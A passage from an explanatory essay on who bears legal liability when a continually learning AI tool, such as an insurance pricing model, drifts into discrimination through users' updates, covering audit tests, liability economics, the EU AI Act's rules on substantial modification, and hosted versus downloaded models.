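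Good records would narrow the dispute. Investigators could prepare 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that suggests the client's race, such as a name, and run them through copies of all three versions. If only the agent's version consistently quotes higher prices to one group, the discrimination first appeared during the agent's use.

That would not prove that the agent was at fault, because Bakman and colleagues' fragile models also behaved well until a small, harmless update changed them. The investigators could therefore apply the agent's inputs to the developer's original model with the same update rule. If the original model stayed fair while the software company's version became discriminatory, the company's retraining probably made the model easier to corrupt. If both became discriminatory, the investigators would suspect the update rule or what the agent entered.

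Economists who study law often favour placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 5,000 agents use the tool and an outside test for discrimination costs each of them $2,000 a year, or $10 million in total. If the software company could build an automatic test into the product for $500,000, this principle would favour holding the company liable. However, agents who never pay for the harm have less reason to be careful about what they teach the tool. The company might also respond to liability by watching its customers closely or switching off learning altogether.

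The AI Act assigns regulatory duties rather than compensation. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the new one documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This works when a software company retrains a model on purpose, but it is less clear who has made the modification when ordinary use pushes a high-risk system outside its planned limits. Treating the insurance agent as the provider would make the person least able to reassess the system responsible for doing so. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibility.

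How much control developers would lose also depends on where the learning happens. A company that runs session adapters on its own servers chooses the update rule, can screen what the model learns from, and can reset it, so the company decides what its users' inputs may change. Wilf-Townsend's argument is therefore weaker for hosted services than for a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, where the developer can't test, correct or even see the later versions.

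Deliberate misuse is easier to judge in principle. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they intentionally change a model to do something illegal. But those users may be hard to find or unable to pay, and it is unclear how responsible the developer should be for building a tool that users could change this way. He expects pressure for regulators to monitor models continuously, examine individual users' versions, or restrict how developers allow models to learn. Monitoring each version would mean watching what its user does with it, which could raise serious privacy concerns.
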